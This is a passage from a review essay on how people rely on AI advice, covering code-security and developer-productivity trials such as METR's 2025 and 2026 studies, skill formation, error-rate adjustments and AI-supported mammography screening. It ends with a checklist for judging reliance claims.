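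Poor prompts may be part of the problem. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately mentioned security to Copilot, although all of them knew that the researchers would assess security. The researchers later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot then fixed 13 of 14 cases of the protocol flaw but left several flaws in the Gmail task unaddressed.

In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 80 freelancers an instruction to use AI, an instruction to store passwords securely, both, or neither. The security instruction made the code more secure, and telling people to use AI as well did not weaken this effect. The effect of AI itself is harder to establish from this experiment, because many participants used it without being told to.

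Evidence is even thinner on coding agents, which can carry out longer tasks with less guidance. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them work with Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. None mentioned security requirements in their first prompts, even after discussing the relevant risks in the interview, and they raised security only when they reviewed the code. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the assistant caused this or whether the developers would have left security until last anyway.

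### Confidence and actual security

Researchers check whether programmers' confidence is justified by asking how secure they think their code is and then inspecting it. Perry and colleagues found that, compared with participants without the AI assistant, those with it rated their own answers as more secure on every task, including the four on which they did worse. On the encryption task, participants who wrote insecure answers rated their security 3.5 on average with the assistant and 2.0 without it. Only two of the 14 unaided participants wrote an insecure answer, so the 2.0 average is based on two people.

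Later studies found overconfidence with and without AI. In Jost and colleagues' study, average ratings ranged only from 5.23 without AI to 5.48 with paid Gemini, although the typical program failed more than half of the checks. Mousavi and colleagues asked developers whether they agreed that they had solved each task securely. The developers disagreed in only eight of 44 cases without Copilot and three of 44 with it, a difference that was not significant. Mousavi and colleagues counted neutral answers as a failure to recognise the problem, which may exaggerate the overconfidence somewhat.

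These studies measured confidence and security on different scales, so they can compare the confidence of different groups but can't measure how overconfident anyone was. Asking programmers for a probability would solve this. If they give their code a 70% chance of having no serious flaw, and only 20% of the programs have none, they are overconfident by 50 percentage points. Researchers should also check whether people are more confident in secure code than in insecure code. Mousavi and colleagues could not do this because they had no fully secure programs.

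### Insecure suggestions or less checking?

An assistant could make code less secure by suggesting worse code than the programmer would have written. Even if its suggestions are no worse, it could lead the programmer to check less carefully. A better model would address the first problem but might worsen the second.

Two studies deliberately supplied insecure suggestions. In one, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), researchers gave 30 professional developers three tasks and either no assistant or one they had altered to suggest vulnerable code. With an assistant that generated code from a written request, 70% to 100% of the programs were vulnerable, depending on the task. With one that only completed what the developer was typing, 30% to 80% were. Assistants may encourage people to copy code without reviewing it, as the researchers suggest, but the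 experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the bad suggestions because no group had an unaltered assistant.

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, tested whether warnings help developers reject insecure AI suggestions. Some of their 76 freelancers used an assistant that suggested storing passwords with MD5, an outdated method. Of those warned that the AI's recommendations were insecure, 32% still accepted weak code, often confident that it was secure.

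A better design would use two versions of each suggestion that work equally well and differ only in whether they contain a particular vulnerability. Programmers would be randomly assigned one version for each task, and another group would work without an assistant. If the vulnerability appeared in 65% of programs after the insecure version and 20% after the sound one, the insecure suggestion would account for the 45-point difference.

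The researchers could also measure checking by planting a flaw in the starting code that everyone receives. If 50% of unaided programmers miss the flaw and 70% of those with a sound assistant miss it, the assistant has reduced successful checking by 20 percentage points, because its suggestions did not create the flaw. The researchers would need to save the conversations, since an assistant might point out the flaw itself and make its user look more careful.

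## Trials of coding assistants and perceived productivity

Programmers can misjudge both how much time an assistant saves them and how secure their code is. To measure the time saved, researchers randomly assign tasks or developers to a condition that allows AI or one that forbids it, then record how long the work takes or how much gets done. If they also ask developers to estimate the savings before and after the work, they can compare those estimates with the measured results.

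Randomizing tasks gives a within-person design, because each developer works under both conditions. The result is usually a percentage:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A result of −20% means that tasks took a fifth less time when AI was allowed.

### Why a reported speed-up is a belief

To report a speed-up, a developer who finishes a task with AI has to estimate how long it would have taken without AI. Suppose a task would take her 60 minutes alone and takes 71 with AI, but she feels that AI cut her time by 20%. She believes the task would have taken 89 minutes without AI (71 ÷ 0.8), and she will probably use AI for the next task too. She doesn't discover the mistake in ordinary work because she never does the same task both ways.

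A developer who knew when AI slowed her down could leave it off for those tasks, so access to it should not make her slower on average. If she overestimates its benefit, she will use it on tasks she would finish sooner by hand, and if she underestimates it, she will do by hand what AI could have done faster.

### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured both developers' beliefs about their productivity and the time they took to complete tasks. The researchers work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants worked on open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. These projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

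Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available. All developers recorded their screens, reported their working time and earned $150 an hour. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

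| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The measured figure comes from a regression:

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

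The logarithms turn the effect of AI into a percentage change, e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Including the forecast adjusts for difficulty, because the tasks with AI allowed were by chance slightly harder. Their average forecast time without AI was 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the other tasks. A plain comparison of average times would have shown a 34% slowdown.

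METR (2025) acknowledged that the evidence is stronger for the developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up than for the slowdown itself. If the true slowdown were only 2%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the developers' final estimate of a 20% speedup would still be wrong by 22 percentage points.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with actual times (0.64 with AI allowed and 0.59 without it). On the tasks where they expected AI to save the most time (a third or more), it did not slow them down. They seem to have had some ability to tell which tasks suited AI, but to have overestimated its benefit for all types of task. These subgroup results are imprecise, but they suggest that the developers would have done better to use AI only on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

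The screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all the developers said they had to modify its code.

AI may also have made the work feel easier. Some developers said it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Less effort would be a sensible reason to use a slower tool, but it doesn't make the developers' estimates correct, because they were specifically estimating completion time in the exit survey.

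### Objections to the slowdown

One objection is that participants may have broken the rules. The researchers found AI use in three of 54 recordings where it was forbidden, and no AI use in about 16% of the recordings where it was allowed. Both deviations make the two conditions more alike, so they would normally make a slowdown look smaller rather than create one.

Becker and colleagues also repeated the analysis in several ways to check whether their choices had produced the result:

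| Analysis | Increase in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 19% |
| Without 25 early tasks that used a different randomization method | 20% |
| Only developers who finished all their assigned tasks | 21% |
| Only developers who used similar editors in both conditions | 24% |
| Length of screen recordings instead of reported times | 25% (24% with reported times for the same tasks) |
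| Extreme assumptions about review time for tasks nobody had reviewed | 14% to 23% |

The small number of developers is a more serious limitation. A method that treats both the developers and their tasks as random samples gives a somewhat wider interval. Since the main interval's lower end is only a 2% slowdown, the trial doesn't firmly establish that AI slows down developers like these in general.

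Inexperience with the tools is another possible explanation, as only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. However, the slowdown did not shrink over their first 50 hours with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours appeared to be faster with AI, which could suggest that the others needed more practice. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, reported having had over 100 hours of experience before the study. Combining the two lowers the estimated benefit for experienced users from roughly 25% to about zero, though two people are too few to settle the question.

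Developers may also have done more work on each task when AI was allowed. The researchers fixed the list of tasks before randomizing it, but developers could still add extra tests or features. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time when AI was allowed, although this difference was not statistically significant. Those who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is some evidence against this explanation for the slowdown. But the trial didn't measure the value of any extra work, so a slower task may sometimes have produced a better result.

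Two further objections remain open. Developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they could have done the tasks without AI when they had more energy. Several also said that taking part had led them to use AI more than was useful.

Becker and colleagues do not claim that AI slows most developers. Their participants knew their code extremely well, and much of what they knew was not written down anywhere the AI could read.

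### The 2026 follow-up

The slowdown result applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
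| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

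Random assignment can't correct for developers choosing which tasks to submit, because it only balances the tasks they do submit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 26%. If she submits only the first 60, a perfectly randomized trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that are hardest by hand, the remaining tasks in the no-AI condition are easier, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

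METR therefore thinks that its estimates understate the benefit. This assumes that AI would have saved more time on the missing tasks. The developers expected that it would, but their expectations had been badly wrong in the first trial. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports the assumption to some extent. It estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The overall estimate was 6%, rising to about 20% if half the tasks and developers were missing and would have shown unusually large savings. The 20% figure illustrates how much selection could matter, but a real correction would require data on the missing work.

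Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they often moved on to another while the agent worked.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone a fixed task. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers then couldn't hold back tasks to avoid doing them by hand, but even more of them might refuse to take part. In any design, researchers should ask participants to list the tasks they are withholding, with forecasts for each, so that readers can judge how much those tasks differ from the ones included.

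### What surveys can add

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they measure only perceived productivity. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave a median answer between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

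Part of the gap between speed and value may arise because people choose different tasks when they have AI. A researcher who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of eight is eight times as fast at that task. But if she would not have made the chart by hand, AI has not saved her seven hours of useful work.

METR's own staff gave lower estimates of added value than any other group in the survey. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic or too sceptical, and the survey can't distinguish between the two. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

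Other evidence suggests that survey results tend to be optimistic. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that positive results were most common among studies of perceived productivity. Neutral and negative results were more common among studies with objective measures or statistical tests.

Estimates based on recordings of people's work with an AI can also overstate its benefit. METR (2026) used conversations between seven of its staff and Claude Code to estimate that AI made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, since people choose to use AI where it helps most.

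### Trials that found gains

Several earlier trials found that AI made developers faster or increased their output. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), freelance programmers wrote a simple JavaScript web server as quickly as they could. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports that this trial had 95 participants and that those randomly assigned to use GitHub Copilot were 55.8% faster. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 21% to 89% and reports that participants estimated their own gain at about 35%, so they underestimated the benefit.

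In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to do a realistic company task with or without three AI features. Borg and colleagues report that the engineers with AI were 21% faster on average, but that the difference was not significant after adjusting for skill and familiarity with the task.

The largest of these studies took place in ordinary workplaces. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes trials by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Access to an AI assistant raised output by 26% on average, with most of the gain going to junior developers.

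The type of task could plausibly explain why METR's 2025 trial found a slowdown when these trials found gains. A simple web server is a small, self-contained program, and the model's training data probably included many similar ones. METR's developers had to fit their changes into very large projects with their own conventions. Older AI models can't explain the slowdown, because METR's participants had the newest models of the four trials.

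Experience probably matters too, but perhaps less than familiarity with the code. At Google, senior engineers gained more from AI than junior ones, the reverse of what Cui and colleagues found. In METR's trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer, who was using Git hooks for the first time, said the work would have taken three more hours without AI. A senior developer may therefore gain a lot from AI in an unfamiliar project and nothing in one she knows well.

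The trials also measured different outcomes. Peng and colleagues, the Google team and METR recorded how long developers took on tasks chosen in advance. Cui and colleagues counted output, such as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A developer can raise that count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, but timing fixed tasks doesn't capture any benefit from new work that AI makes worthwhile.

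Non-randomized studies from 2026 also suggest that more code need not mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate that AI tools together raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that pull requests per active developer roughly doubled at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output.

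### Learning and maintenance

Using AI to save time could leave developers without the skills they need to check its work later. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once, with or without a GPT-4o-based assistant. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. They then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works, what pieces of code do and how to find errors in them.

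The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, but 4.15 ÷ 27 is about 15%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

AI did not significantly reduce the average time. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished. The time limit may therefore have hidden some of the benefit.

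Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all their code were the fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, but scored only 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it can't show whether the difference would last.

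Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping AI out of their control group as well. In their first pilot, 35% of the people in the no-AI condition used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second despite stricter warnings. They then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. If a quarter of a control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as everyone else, the trial will measure a true saving of 20 minutes as 15.

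AI could also save one developer time while making the code harder for the next one to change. Borg and colleagues tested this in two phases with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application with or without AI. In the second, different developers each extended one of these programs, assigned at random, without AI.

The developers who took over the code took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the original author had used AI. This is reassuring, but the study tested only one round of changes to a small application in late 2024, before coding agents were common. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI, but the researchers treat that comparison as observational, and only the maintenance result comes from a randomized trial.

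## Applying an experimental result to real use

A hospital whose AI is wrong on 5% of cases can't expect the same overall effect as the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which the AI was wrong on 47%. But it can estimate the effect if a study reports separately how people responded to correct and wrong advice.

### Adjusting for a different error rate

The person in the 100-case table follows 40% of the advice that contradicts her initial answer, whether it is correct or wrong. Her initial answer is right in half of the cases where the AI is wrong (15 of 30) and wrong in about 36% of the cases where the AI is right (25 of 70). This gives two formulas:

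errors the AI causes = cases × AI's error rate × 0.5 × 0.4

errors the AI corrects = cases × (1 − AI's error rate) × 0.357 × 0.4

| AI's error rate | Errors caused in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 71 | 29 more errors |
| 30% (the original table) | 60 | 100 | 40 fewer errors |
| 5% | 10 | 136 | 126 fewer errors |

The person behaves the same way in every row, but the advice makes her decisions worse in the first row and better in the others. The harm and benefit cancel out when about 42% of the advice is wrong. A study in which half the advice was wrong could correctly report that the AI made people less accurate, but a reader who applied that finding to a good AI would wrongly expect it to make people less accurate too.

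The same adjustment works for overrides, where people reject the AI's answer. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was wrong 25% of the time. People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, about two harmful overrides for every helpful one. They rejected about 28% of the correct advice (20.8 ÷ 75) and 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 ÷ 25). If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and these rates stayed the same, there would be about 14 harmful overrides for every helpful one. That ratio is probably too high, since people would presumably override the AI less if they knew it was that accurate.

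The relevant error rate is the AI's rate on the cases people actually see. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted 77% of an AI's correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones. The AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions (62%), a high rate because the researchers had selected questions on which it had low confidence. Such a rate might be realistic for a product that handles easy cases itself and passes only the doubtful ones to a person.

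### Whether people miss more errors when errors are rare

These calculations assume that people follow the same share of wrong advice however rarely it appears. Research on visual search gives some reason to doubt this. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, so they may also miss a larger share of an AI's mistakes when those mistakes are rare.

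Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on professionals. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

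All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those seven were not too faint to see. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%). That difference was not significant, but it fits a change of criterion, in which people who rarely see a target want more evidence before they report one. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were being studied.

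Studies of other searches found similar effects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

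Monitoring automation is closer to checking an AI's advice, but the evidence on it is less consistent. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) asked 73 people to watch three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation failed only twice, missing one target and raising one false alarm. The miss was noticed by 34% of people and the false alarm by 67%. Nobody watched a less reliable version, so the study can't show that the rarity of failures caused the poor detection.

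Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) varied reliability in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*. Detection stayed mostly the same on displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. However, each of the 96 participants watched all three displays at once and may have formed a single opinion of the whole system.

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues avoided that problem by giving different people automation with different levels of reliability. In a flight simulation, people had to catch malfunctions that the automation missed. They did about equally well whether it missed two or seven of every 16 malfunctions, although there were only 24 people in the experiment. Those whose automation alternated between the two levels caught many more. By contrast, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites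 an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable.

It is therefore sensible to repeat the calculation with a worse assumption. Suppose that when the AI's error rate is 5%, the person in the example follows all the wrong advice that contradicts her, instead of 40% of it. The AI then causes 25 errors in 1,000 cases instead of 10, still far fewer than the 136 it corrects. The advice would do more harm than good only if an error it caused were more than about five times as harmful as one it corrected. But wrong recommendations would do 2.5 times as much damage as the experiment suggested, which matters a great deal if a few of them are dangerous.

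### Differences in people, stakes and models

Most participants in these experiments are laypeople or crowdworkers, not the people who will use the AI. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, about 45% of the studies used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. This may make a moderate difference. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested tutoring decisions, the over-reliance rate was 66% among tutors and 75.5% among people recruited online. Both figures probably include mistakes people would have made anyway, since the study also reports an over-reliance rate for a group that received no AI suggestions.

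Some experiments also simulate the AI, and its planted mistakes may be easier or harder to notice than a real system's.

Low stakes could make people in experiments careless. In an experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with AI answered more accurately when they were paid for accuracy, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. We can't infer from small payments what a doctor would do when a patient's life is at risk.

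Time pressure probably works in the opposite direction, because many experiments give people one task and few interruptions. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said they checked AI output less when they were in a hurry or the task was unimportant. Foroughi and colleagues found that people detected fewer automation failures under a high workload. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. An experiment that lets people concentrate on one case at a time may therefore underestimate how many errors they would miss on a busy day.

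Professionals may also follow advice to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the problem, mock jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case, more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. A radiologist who fears such a verdict has a reason to act on alarms that she would dismiss in an experiment.

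The AI also changes. A reader can put a new model's error rate into the formulas, but the new model may make different mistakes or present them more persuasively, and adjusting the old data can't account for that.

A developer's reported accuracy is also not always a safe guide to the error rate in use. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had little chance of noticing these error rates because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

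### Evidence from real deployments

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in routine breast cancer screening to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas.

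Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers surfaced between screenings or within two years in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This difference was not statistically significant, but it met the trial's standard for showing that AI was not meaningfully worse. Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

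The trial compared two complete ways of organising screening, and its outcomes don't include how often radiologists followed the AI. The gain could have come from the marks, from the extra attention to high-risk mammograms, or from both. The result is compatible with the large harm Taib and colleagues found on cancers the AI had missed. Radiologists may be just as vulnerable to those mistakes in practice and still find more cancers overall, because the mistakes are rare.

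How the work is organised can also change the results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that AI raised the number of women called back for more tests in some programmes and lowered it in others. The difference seemed to depend more on the chosen risk threshold and the procedure for settling disagreements than on the algorithm.

A German study recorded something much closer to reliance. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. The AI tagged some mammograms as normal from the start. It also had a "safety net" that worked like a two-stage experiment. If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared and the radiologist could change the assessment.

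Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. This is a switch fraction from real work, but it covers only one kind of disagreement and doesn't show how well radiologists judged the alerts, because the researchers did not yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Two invented outcomes show how much depends on this:

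| Cancers among the rejected alerts | Correct alerts accepted | False alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 204 of 224 (91%) | 873 of 2,009 (43%) |
| 200 | 204 of 404 (50%) | 873 of 1,829 (48%) |

In the first row, radiologists are good at telling correct alerts from false ones. In the second, they are hardly better than chance.

The study also shows that an AI's mistakes can be rare. Radiologists using the AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms it had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. By contrast, in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the AI had missed a cancer in 14 of 60 cases.

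Cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI after statistical adjustment (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), but the comparison was not randomized. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some made that choice after seeing its "normal" tag. The developer updated the AI models three times during the study and employs some of the researchers.

There is less evidence on language models in everyday medical practice. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis with a language model, by Goh and colleagues, which used written cases. In firms, the coding-assistant trials by Cui and colleagues reported output as their main result, which can't show whether developers rejected bad suggestions.

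### What a deployment would have to log

To measure reliance in real use, an organisation would need to record the following for each case:

- the advice exactly as it appeared, with the time and the version of the model
- whether the person opened it
- the person's answer before seeing it
- the final decision
- the correct answer, once someone establishes it.

If asking people for an initial answer every time is impractical, the organisation can withhold the advice in a small, random share of cases where this is safe, and compare those decisions with the ones people make with advice.

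Organisations also need correct answers for a random sample of cases in which the person and the AI agreed. Otherwise, they will overlook mistakes that both made. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed 45 cancers on mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had read first. The first reader had also missed 32 of these cancers. The AI had flagged the other 13 and the second reader dismissed the flags, so better use of the AI's advice could have prevented only those 13 misses.

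Sánchez suggests studying the rate at which clinicians override an AI as a possible safety indicator. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing the correct answers, because it can fall when the AI improves or when clinicians stop checking its advice.

Measuring how people respond to rare AI errors also takes a lot of data. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the person is initially right in half of those, only 25 cases in 1,000 can be used to measure how often wrong advice changes a right answer. Estimating that rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 92 such cases, or about 3,700 cases in total. If the AI is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, the total rises to about 37,000.

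The method Evans and colleagues used could reduce this number. The radiologists had agreed to take part, the inserted mammograms carried fictitious names, and the researchers kept the results out of official records. A hospital could insert known cases in the same way and attach wrong AI advice to some of them. It would have to insert them slowly to keep the errors rare.

### A checklist for reading a claim about reliance

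- **What did the researchers measure?** A rating of trust or a stated intention is not evidence of what people did.
- **What is the comparison?** Look for an unaided group, the AI's own score on the same cases, or both, depending on the claim.
- **Did people answer before seeing the advice?** If not, look for an unaided group before treating agreement as reliance.
- **What is the denominator?** Don't compare over-reliance rates from two studies unless they use the same one.
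- **What happened with correct advice?** A fall in over-reliance means little without this figure.
- **How often was the AI wrong?** Recalculate the result with the error rate expected in use, then again on the assumption that people catch fewer of the errors.
- **Where did the errors come from?** Check whether researchers wrote them or the AI made them, and how well unaided people did on the same cases.
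- **How many people and how many wrong recommendations does the result rest on?** Thousands of decisions may include only a few different AI errors.
- **Who took part, and under what conditions?** Look for relevant expertise, time pressure, real consequences and feedback on past decisions.
- **Which model and which way of working did the study test?** A result for a whole screening programme doesn't show what the advice did, and a result for an old model may not apply to its replacement.
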